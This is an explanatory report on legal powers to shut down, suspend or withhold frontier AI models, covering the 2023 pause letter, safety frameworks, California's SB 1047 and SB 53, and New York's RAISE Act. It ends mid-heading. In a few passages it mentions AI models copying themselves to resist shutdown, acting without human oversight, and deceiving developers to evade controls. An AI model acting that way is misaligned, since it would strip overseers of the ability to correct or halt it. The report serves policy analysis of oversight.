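# Shutdown, suspension and market withdrawal in the AI laws of 2023 to 2025

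## What it means for a law to be able to stop an AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build by training very large neural networks on text, images and code. Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe, the United States, China, South Korea and Canada have passed or proposed laws that cover such systems, and several of these include some way to stop one. One law requires a company to be able to switch its model off, even if nobody ever orders it to. Another requires a company to hold back a model that the company itself judges too dangerous. Elsewhere, an official can order the product off the market.

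### Four kinds of stop

Product, drug and aviation law had each of these devices long before anyone trained a language model.

A stop-capability rule requires a company to be technically able to halt its product, even if it never has to. For example, manufacturers must fit most industrial machines for the European market with an emergency stop.

A stop duty requires the company or operator to halt, or not to proceed, once a stated condition is met. Under US aviation rules, for example, a pilot must end a flight if the aircraft becomes unairworthy.

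A stop power is the authority of a regulator, minister or court to order a halt. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, which its *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend one already under way.

A court injunction is a stop power held by a judge. It is a separate category because a judge cannot start the process; somebody has to sue, present evidence and win. Under US drug law, for example, the government can ask a federal court to bar a company from shipping adulterated medicines.

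A law can require an off switch, impose a duty to stop, or give a regulator the power to order a stop, without doing the other two. A company with an off switch and no duty to use it can leave a dangerous model running. A company with a duty to stop decides for itself, at least at first, whether the condition for stopping has been met. A regulator without the power to order a stop can only ask the company to stop. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) makes FDA's comments to a company running a drug trial "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with them.

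### Who can stop a model at each stage

Training starts with a neural network full of random numbers. The developer runs huge amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips, and a learning procedure gradually adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the data well. A large run takes weeks or months. The trained numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

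The developer can readily halt a training run, and so can the owner of the data centre if the developer rents its chips. A government can give orders to either, provided the company is within its jurisdiction and somebody has told the government about the run. Inspectors cannot get hold of a half-trained model and examine it as they would a toaster bought in a shop. But they can make developers report compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, which is one reason lawmakers so often use compute to decide whom a law covers.

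Most leading models reach the public as a hosted service. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, or that a cloud company runs for it, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can easily, in technical terms, cut off one customer, one country or everybody, and a cloud company that resells the model can do the same to its own customers. But the developer's staff often use a model before any customer does. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counts this internal use as deployment. Under the proposal, a developer unable to keep users from getting help with a bioweapon would have to withhold the model from its own employees too. A law that covers only products on the market may miss the period of internal use before release.

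Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have published the weights of models as files that anyone can download. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals without contacting the developer. The developer can stop publishing the weights, and a website can take the file down, but neither step removes the copies people have already made. Developers can't recall stolen copies either, so METR wanted them to have security strong enough to prevent weight theft before they build a model that could help with bioweapons. METR also warned that models able to acquire resources and copy themselves might be impractical to shut down if even a small number of people supported them.

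### The pause letter and the safety frameworks

The best-known demand for a general halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter, which had 31,810 signatories by the institute's later count, called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check compliance. The letter did not ask for a halt to AI development in general, and it cited human cloning and human germline modification as precedents where society had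 held back.

Fortune (2023) pointed out that the signatories had not explained how anyone would verify a pause. "More powerful than GPT-4" is also hard to turn into a legal test, because there is no agreed scale for measuring the power of a model that nobody has trained yet.

No government imposed the moratorium. Developers instead began adopting safety frameworks, written policies that set levels of dangerous capability, commit the developer to test for them and list the protections it will add when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy, and acknowledged that it "implicitly" required a temporary halt to training more powerful models if safety work fell behind. METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general recipe a week later. Readers worried that the recipe would seem to offer a replacement for regulation, so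 METR reworded it a month later to rule that out. The British government also urged companies to adopt such policies, which Anthropic welcomed in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models. They also report that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that a company that slowed down alone would let less responsible rivals take the lead. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit.

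A threshold-and-safeguard obligation is the legal version of a safety framework. It requires developers to define risk or capability levels, test models for them, and add protections when a model reaches one. Development can continue if the protections are sufficient.

Critics say that, in policy, these frameworks took the place of a pause. Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, complained in October 2023 that company leaders were using scaling policies to make a moratorium look extreme. They also said that people they lobbied had concluded there was an acceptable way to keep going. Campos, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), objected that the policies' framing implied a long halt to scaling was not an option.

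Defenders say that the frameworks contain a conditional pause. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and that a framework puts this in writing beforehand by having the developer stop at a specified capability until it meets specified safety targets. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, wanted governments to make such frameworks compulsory.

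In legal terms, the critics and the defenders disagree about the pause option, which is the legal authority to halt development or release for a time, whether of one model or of a whole class. A class-wide pause, or moratorium, binds every developer above some threshold. Have the AI laws written since the letter kept a pause option open to governments, or have duties to set thresholds and add safeguards left governments only the power to act against one model at a time?

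Calls for a moratorium have continued. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 130,000 people have signed it. In January 2026 members of the House of Lords pressed for an international moratorium on superintelligence. A British minister rejected the idea, saying the best protection was for the country to lead in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*).

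### Four test situations

Stop provisions that look alike on paper come apart when they meet the same facts. Four hypothetical situations cover the main cases.

1. A model in training. Partway through a run, the developer's own tests show that the model can give real help with a biological weapon. No customer has used it, and possibly no outsider knows. METR had advice for a company in this position: do not deploy the model until you can reliably prevent misuse, and if your security could not keep a thief out, lock up the weights as well as you can and build no more models with that capability until it could. The legal difficulty is whether the developer has to tell anyone, and whether the people it tells can order the run to stop.

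2. A hosted model. A model sold through the developer's own servers causes a serious incident. Suppose it helps an attacker break into a hospital's network and patients come to harm. The developer can switch the model off at once, so the difficulty lies elsewhere. Thousands of businesses may rely on the service, the developer may deny that its model was to blame, and one country's order may leave the same model running for everyone outside its borders.

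3. Released weights. Thousands of people have already downloaded the same model's weights. An order to the developer can end downloads from its own site and perhaps block the next version. It does nothing about a copy on a laptop in another country, and there is no register of who holds one. A law might still reach the companies that build products on the weights, or punish the developer for having published them.

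4. All developers at once. A government wants every developer above a compute threshold to stop training for six months. No developer has broken a rule and no test has produced an alarming result. A power that depends on evidence against a particular model is therefore useless here, however strong it is. The government would need authority over the whole class, a way to check that the runs had really stopped, and some answer to the developers it cannot reach.

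The hosted model is the easiest case for most laws because it most resembles an ordinary defective product. Released weights are hard to stop for technical reasons that no wording of a law can remove. In the other two situations, whether a law can stop the model depends much more on what lawmakers wrote.

### Six questions for every text

A legal power to stop an AI model can be described by who decides, what triggers the decision, which stage it covers, how long it lasts, what review is available, and what penalty applies. The clinical hold, which the FDA has used for decades, shows how these points are settled in a mature system.

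The agency decides without going to court first. In AI law the decision may instead fall to the developer, a minister, a state attorney general or a judge, who differ in what they know and how fast they can act.

The trigger for a clinical hold is broad. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations, Part 3*, FDA insisted that it could impose a hold over a deficiency that the rule does not list, if the deficiency posed an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness and injury to human subjects". Other fields use numbers. Campos cites the US nuclear regulator, which requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical core damage rate of one in 10,000 years, and criticizes Anthropic's first policy for calling some risks "unlikely" without explaining the word. A numerical trigger limits the decision-maker's discretion, but it also requires somebody who can measure the risk. METR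 conceded in 2023 that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, with no assurance that tests could catch early warnings without constant false alarms.

The FDA can act before a clinical trial begins or while it is running, well before a medicine goes on sale. The corresponding stage for AI is training or internal testing. Many product laws apply only once a product goes on sale.

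A clinical hold has no set length; the trial resumes when FDA allows it. The 2023 letter named a minimum period. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky sketched a pause that would end when it was clear how to make some further progress with negligible catastrophic risk, and a new pause would begin before developers went beyond that point. He thought that alternating pauses and small steps forward could plausibly last for decades. His pause would also cover algorithmic improvements and production of the most useful chips, not just the training runs that the letter's signatories had in view. Rules can also delay development without an order to stop. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano suggested that governments might require new protective measures before developers train larger models, and some of those measures could take a fairly long time to build.

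Review covers what the company can do if it thinks the order is wrong. When FDA drew up the clinical hold rule, it promised to try to discuss and resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold. Several commenters still wanted a better appeals mechanism, and one complained that the promise might mean only a casual attempt at a telephone call. But an order that has to wait for a hearing will come late for a model that is already doing harm, and the hearing may be pointless once the developer has published the weights.

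A law's power to stop a model also depends on the penalty for disobeying it. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), if a company fails to halt a drug trial under certain kinds of hold, the FDA has grounds to end its authorisation to test the drug at all. The company therefore risks losing the product, whereas an AI developer that faces only a fine can weigh it against what it earns by leaving the model on.

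## California's SB 1047 and its full-shutdown requirement

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in the California legislature on 7 February 2024. Both houses had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill combined a requirement that developers be able to stop a model, a duty to stop it, and a route to a court order. Its successive drafts show which of these provisions legislators were willing to weaken.

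### Which models the bill covered

The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

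The compute test and the cost test interacted, so falling prices for computing power would have raised the effective threshold without any vote. A price of $100 million for 10^26 operations is one dollar for every 10^18 operations. At half that price, a developer could have used 2 × 10^26 operations before passing the cost test. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figures by regulation, but the $100 million was fixed in the statute and moved only with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, accepted that the legislature might have to lower the $100 million figure if dangerous models became cheap to train.

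No model then in existence was large enough for the bill to cover. The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced systems of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25. They did not claim much precision for either number, writing that a 10^25 model might one day be able to do catastrophic harm and that 10^26 models might turn out to be completely harmless.

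The bill covered only very large harms, which it called "critical harms." These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

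### The off switch

Section 22602(k) defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of a covered model controlled by the developer, and the operation of all derivatives controlled by the developer. Derivatives included unmodified copies of the model and copies combined with other software. Section 22603(a)(2) required the developer, before it began training, to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", a word the bill left undefined.

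A developer that trains and serves a model on its own machines has most of what this clause required. The harder cases are copies on rented servers and copies that a cloud company sells to its customers under a contract with the developer. The bill did not define control. The February draft expressly included computers "remotely provided by agreement", but the final text omitted those words, so a developer could have argued that a reseller's copies were the reseller's responsibility.

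Blocking one customer or withdrawing one feature would not have met the definition of a full shutdown, although a developer could plan for such smaller steps as well. The same clause contained the bill's only instruction about the harm a shutdown might cause. It required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a hospital system or a power company depended on the model, the developer would have had to consider them first, but the clause did not forbid it to go ahead.

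The bill set no length for a shutdown and no criteria for ending one. Unlike a drug company under a clinical hold, the developer could restart when its own rules allowed, as long as the restart did not violate another part of the law.

### A trigger the developer wrote for itself

The bill left developers to set the conditions for using the switch. Section 22603(a)(3) required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training, and paragraph (H) required the protocol to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would enact a full shutdown. Section 22603(a)(4) required the developer to ensure that the protocol was "implemented as written" and to make senior staff responsible for compliance. The protocol had to state that compliance was required to train, operate or possess the model.

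SB 1047 would have legally bound each developer to its own protocol, so the duty to shut down a model would have varied between companies. If a developer had promised to shut down any model that gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and its tests then found such help, failing to shut the model down would have broken state law. A second developer that had promised to shut down only after a confirmed attack with mass casualties could have kept its model running after the same test result without breaching its protocol.

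A very lax trigger would have carried some legal risk. The bill required the protocol to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check compliance. It also required protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In judging reasonable care, a court could have considered the protocol's quality and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, though neither would have been conclusive. A trigger far weaker than those of rival companies would therefore have been harder to defend, but the comparison would have helped the state very little if every company had chosen a weak one.

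Developers would have had to publish redacted copies of these documents and send them to the state Attorney General, who could have demanded the full text. They could have redacted text to protect trade secrets, confidential information or public safety, so the public might not have seen the exact shutdown conditions. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

The developer could also change its trigger. The protocol had to describe how the developer could modify it, and the developer had to publish any material change within 30 days, but nobody had to approve the change beforehand. Companies do rewrite such promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Under SB 1047, a company doing the same could have followed its own amendment procedure and published the new version. The Attorney General would then have had to persuade a judge that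 the weaker protocol fell below reasonable care.

### The ban on use and release

Section 22603(c) contained the only duty to stop whose condition the legislature wrote itself. A developer could not make a covered model or a derivative available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same ban applied to the developer's own use of the model for anything except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. It would therefore have applied to an AI company that used its newest model to work on its own software before release. This would have closed the gap that METR had pointed to when it counted internal use as deployment.

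Before any such use or release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer made the initial judgment of which risks were unreasonable, and a court would have reviewed that judgment only if the Attorney General sued. The clause was not limited to the day of release, so a developer that kept selling access to a model after learning that it posed an unreasonable risk would, on a natural reading, have breached the ban.

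The ban did not cover training, so a developer could lawfully keep training and testing a model that was too dangerous to release, unless its own protocol required it to stop or the developer failed to take reasonable care.

### A second switch at the data centre

Many developers rent the computers they train on, and section 22604 put duties on operators of large computing clusters, defined as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that minimum, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and keep records for seven years that the Attorney General could request.

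The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that the customer was using to train or operate its models. This would have let a company other than the developer shut the models down.

However, the operator had no duty to use it. The February draft mentioned "the event of an emergency" without saying who would declare one, and the final version dropped the phrase. A cloud company does not normally see the results of its customer's safety tests, and the bill did not require the developer to share them. The bill also did not protect the cloud company if a customer sued over an unnecessary shutdown. An operator would be very unlikely to cut off a customer worth hundreds of millions of dollars without an official order, and no official had the authority to give one. The section also added little where a developer trained in its own data centre, because it was written for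 operators with customers.

### The state had to go to court

The bill created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations on matters such as the compute thresholds. Neither the board nor the Government Operations Agency could order anyone to stop a model. Under section 22606 the Attorney General could sue over a violation and ask for an injunction, damages and any other relief the court considered appropriate. A judge could have ordered a shutdown under these general words, but the state would first have needed to find out about the problem, identify a breach and gather evidence, much of which the developer would hold.

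Fines were available only if a violation caused death, injury, damage to property or theft, or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that never built a shutdown capability might have faced an injunction but no fine if its model did no harm. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that only just met the $100 million threshold, that was $10 million and then $30 million. A company with a profitable model could decide to pay, so the injunction, which a court could enforce by punishing disobedience, was the more serious threat. Cloud operators that broke section 22604 risked $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations, all small sums compared with the price of one large training contract.

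### The four test situations

If a developer had found partway through a training run that its model could give real help with a biological weapon, SB 1047 would have ensured that it had a means of stopping the run. Whether it had to stop would have depended mainly on its own safety and security protocol. The developer would probably not have had to tell anyone at once. The bill required reports within 72 hours of specified safety incidents, such as theft of the weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting without a user's request in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, but a worrying test result was not one of them. The first compliance statement to the Attorney General was due within 30 days after the developer first used or released the model outside training and testing. The most likely way for the state to learn of the run in time was for an employee to tell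 the Attorney General. The bill protected whistleblowers who reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law.

The hosted model that helps an attacker break into a hospital's network is an easier case. The developer could have switched the model off everywhere, since the definition of full shutdown had no geographical limit. It would have had to report the attack within 72 hours if the attack showed a critical failure of controls that increased the risk of a critical harm. But injury to patients at one hospital might fall well short of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and the ban on making a model available depended on the risk of harm at that scale. The Attorney General would have had to argue that the attack was evidence of a much larger danger, or that the developer had breached its protocol. If a breach had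 caused the injuries, the developer could have been fined even though the injuries did not amount to a critical harm.

The bill's definition of full shutdown did not cover copies of a model's weights that people had already downloaded. The developer would have had to shut down the copies it still controlled, and a court might have ordered it to take down the download page. The bill controlled open weights mainly before publication, by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that released a model despite this ban could have faced damages and fines.

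The bill gave the state no power to act against a class of developers that had broken no rule. The Attorney General could act only against a particular company that had committed a violation. The Government Operations Agency could change the compute thresholds, but this only changed which developers had to write protocols, run tests and build off switches. Each developer chose its own shutdown conditions, so the same warning might have led one company to shut down its models while its competitors kept theirs running.

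### What changed between February and August

The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), introduced by Wiener, required a shutdown capability only when a developer could not make a "positive safety determination". Before training, the developer had to consider whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. If it could, it certified the finding under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to build the shutdown capability and keep it until it could make the determination.

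Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer has to train a model before it can test it. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought they had misread the bill. In its analysis for a 2 April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the committee pointed out that a developer only had to find out whether it could make the determination, and could still train the model under safeguards if it could not. The staff expected that most developers would be unable to make the determination, so nearly every new frontier model would need what they called a "kill switch".

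The committee was right about the determination, but the February text contained a separate limit on training. Section 22603(b)(9) required developers not to start a training run if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This stop duty was the strongest pause-like provision in any version of the bill. It would have been difficult to apply, because the developer had to judge the capabilities of a model that did not yet exist.

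The California Legislature's version history lists ten amendments to the bill between 20 March and 22 August. In April the Legislature renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption". On 5 June it added the $100 million test and narrowed the definition of full shutdown, which had covered computers in the possession of any "person", to the computers of developers and cluster operators. It also excluded models that users had received under standard licences not individually negotiated, which is how most open-weight models circulate.

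The Assembly privacy committee rewrote these provisions two weeks later. It removed the exemption, arguing that it made little sense to ask developers to certify a model's safety before the model existed, so every covered model now needed an off switch. It also replaced the wording about licences with a simpler reference to control, and deleted the duty not to start a risky training run. The staff explained the other main changes under separate headings but did not explain this deletion.

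The versions compare as follows.

| | February, as introduced | June, committee text | August, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models needing an off switch | Covered models without a positive safety determination | Every covered model | Every covered model |
| Reach of a full shutdown | The model and all copies and derivatives, on computers in the possession of any "person" | Training, the model, and derivatives under the developer's control | Training, and the model and derivatives under the developer's control |
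| Starting to train at unreasonable risk | Developer must refrain | No express rule | No express rule |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Developer must refrain from commercial, public or widespread use | Ban on commercial or public use | Ban on commercial or public use, and on most internal use |
| Court orders named in the bill | Injunction, deletion of the model and weights, full shutdown | Injunction, deletion of the model and weights, full shutdown | Injunction, and other relief the court thinks appropriate |
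| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of the cost of training compute, where there is harm or an imminent threat |
| New state body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division under a new board | Board of Frontier Models, with no division |

Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. The committee's staff worried that "refrain" might only require a company to try its best not to release a dangerous model, so they replaced the word with a flat prohibition. The final text then extended the prohibition to the developer's internal use.

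Smaller changes of wording favoured developers. In February the protocol had to describe the conditions that would "require" a full shutdown, and from June it had to describe the conditions under which the developer "would enact" one. A company could have argued that the later phrase called for a prediction of its behaviour, though its duty to implement the protocol as written suggests otherwise. In June the protocol still had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce an unreasonably risky model. By August the developer's duty was to take reasonable care, so a careful company could comply even if its model turned out to be dangerous.

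In August, amendments removed full shutdown and deletion from the remedies named in the bill. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presented the new wording on injunctions as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court can grant an injunction against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The removal probably mattered less than it appeared to, because a judge could still order either remedy under the general wording. But a judge asked to shut down a major commercial product would have had less evidence that the legislature wanted it. The February draft had also said that the Attorney General "shall" sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law, and the final text changed this to "may".

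The same amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office for overseeing these models. In earlier drafts, the division would have issued guidance on which AI events were likely to justify a state of emergency and what the Governor could then order. A committee would have advised the Governor on when to proclaim one. These clauses gave the Governor no new authority, and under the drafts the guidance did not limit the Governor's existing authority. But they were the closest the bill came to preparing the state to halt AI systems without a lawsuit.

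### The dispute over open weights

Developers and users of open-weight models commented most on the shutdown requirement. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune in August 2024 that a compulsory kill switch would devastate open-source work because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody could later delete. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that promotes open development, objected in an open letter that the developer of a downloaded model no longer controls it and so cannot shut down all its derivatives (quoted in Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024).

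In June, Assembly committee staff wrote that developers would need shutdown capabilities only for models they controlled, and that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". A developer could build the capability into the hardware it used to train or run a model, without changing the model itself. The final definition supports the staff's reading, since it did not cover copies that other people held on their own computers. The AI Alliance's letter criticized an earlier draft, describing a requirement to halt all derivatives and a test of similar performance on benchmarks that the legislature had removed on 5 June.

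A better objection concerned the rules on release. The ban in section 22603(c) applied to derivatives no matter who controlled them, and the developer had to consider what other people might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. Since a company cannot recall published weights, it would have had to judge these risks correctly before release.

The committee's figures show how much this could demand of developers. It cited a leaked estimate that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible until someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute at which the bill covered a new model. Staff doubted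 whether any developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning, and left the problem to later regulation.

The August text may have accidentally solved part of this problem. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars, and such fine-tuning is the usual way to remove a model's refusals. A court might have treated the wording as a drafting error or held the developer responsible for the original model anyway.

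Of the large American companies, Meta had the most at stake. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported Meta's claim that people had downloaded its Llama 3 model 20 million times since April. The bill would not have covered that model, which was too small, but it might have covered its successors. A Meta representative said the bill would be hard to fix by amendment. Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, had signalled in a letter of 23 July that it could support the bill with changes.

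Others objected to regulating the general-purpose technology at all. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued that lawmakers should regulate the applications of AI instead, much as they do not hold the maker of an electric motor responsible for every machine that contains one. The Chamber of Commerce made the same point to the Assembly committee. Ng's argument is strongest for ordinary products built on a model. It is weaker for the harms in SB 1047, because an attacker who uses a model to design a weapon will not submit the application for approval, and the model's developer may be the only company able to prevent the harm.

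### A law built from company practice

The committee's staff described the bill as modest and wrote that its risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers "already claim to implement". Senate staff had made a similar case in April, listing seven companies that had promised the White House in 2023 to test their systems before release and protect unreleased weights: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Wiener said he had modelled the duties on the best practices of leading developers.

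This was a fair description of most of the bill. The safety and security protocol is a legally binding safety framework, and the duties to test and add safeguards are a threshold-and-safeguard obligation. SB 1047 added an enforceable requirement for a shutdown capability, a written condition for using it, and a release ban that did not depend on company policy.

Legislators knew that some people wanted a stronger measure, since both committees' analyses reproduced the 2023 pause letter's call for a moratorium. The Assembly's staff also assured readers that the bill created no licensing system and did not ban AI above a compute threshold. Even the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, supported the bill. The Senate analysis reported that the institute wanted changes including a broader definition of hazardous capability, independent audits and limits on private money for a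 planned public computing cluster, but none of the reported changes was a power to pause.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he opposed regulating models according to their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on better evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

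The first objection, which the Chamber of Commerce had also made in the spring, was partly right. Size is a crude measure of danger, as the Assembly's staff admitted when they provided for regulators to revise the compute threshold. But if a small model can be as dangerous as a large one, that is a reason to cover more models, which would have made the bill more burdensome and even less popular with industry. The complaint about settings applies better to decisions on loans or medical care than to mass-casualty weapons, where the danger depends on what the model can do and who gets hold of it.

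None of these reasons concerned the shutdown requirement. Newsom did not argue that a shutdown capability was unworkable, or that a court should never order a company to use one. The veto still ended California's attempt to require that capability. SB 53, the successor he signed a year later, kept the duty to publish a safety framework but left out the full shutdown, an idea that later reappeared in federal bills.

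## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which put disclosure in place of stop clauses

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 covers many of the same companies and dangers as SB 1047 but relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The Act does not require an off switch, forbid the release of a dangerous model or let officials halt one. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature deleted that ban early in 2026, before the law had applied to anyone.

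### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its cost test. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a huge training run but little revenue would be exempt from most of the Act, whereas SB 1047 would have covered it in full.

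The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 had set its damage threshold at $500 million.

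A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the protections it then applies, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. The framework must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that internal risk. The California Legislature exempted these summaries and incident reports from the state's public records law, so the public cannot obtain them. For each new model, the company publishes a report that summarizes its risk assessments.

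A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and actual catastrophes, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) leaves out this last case when it describes the definition as a high bar that only deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe can meet.

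Employees who assess or manage these risks can report dangers to the authorities without retaliation, and large developers must give them a way to report anonymously within the company. Only the Attorney General can enforce the developers' duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### What became of SB 1047's stop provisions

Of the six provisions in SB 1047 that could have helped to stop a model, one has a full counterpart in SB 53.

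| SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 (as signed) |
|---|---|
| Developer must be able to carry out a full shutdown before training starts | None |
| Safety protocol must state the conditions for a full shutdown | Framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, but need not mention shutdown |
| Developer must implement its protocol as written | Large developer must implement and comply with its framework |
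| No commercial, public or most internal use at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments before release or extensive internal use |
| Operators of large computing clusters must be able to cut off a customer's training or models | None |
| Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction | Attorney General can ask for a civil penalty |

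SB 53 requires a developer to publish how it reviews risk assessments before it releases a model, whereas SB 1047 imposed a duty to act at that stage. A framework that leaves the final release decision to the chief executive would probably satisfy SB 53.

SB 53 also lacks the duty of reasonable care that SB 1047 imposed alongside its protocols. Nothing in SB 53 lets a court reject a framework because its thresholds are too high, as long as the framework covers the ten subjects and the company follows it.

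### Why the stop provisions went

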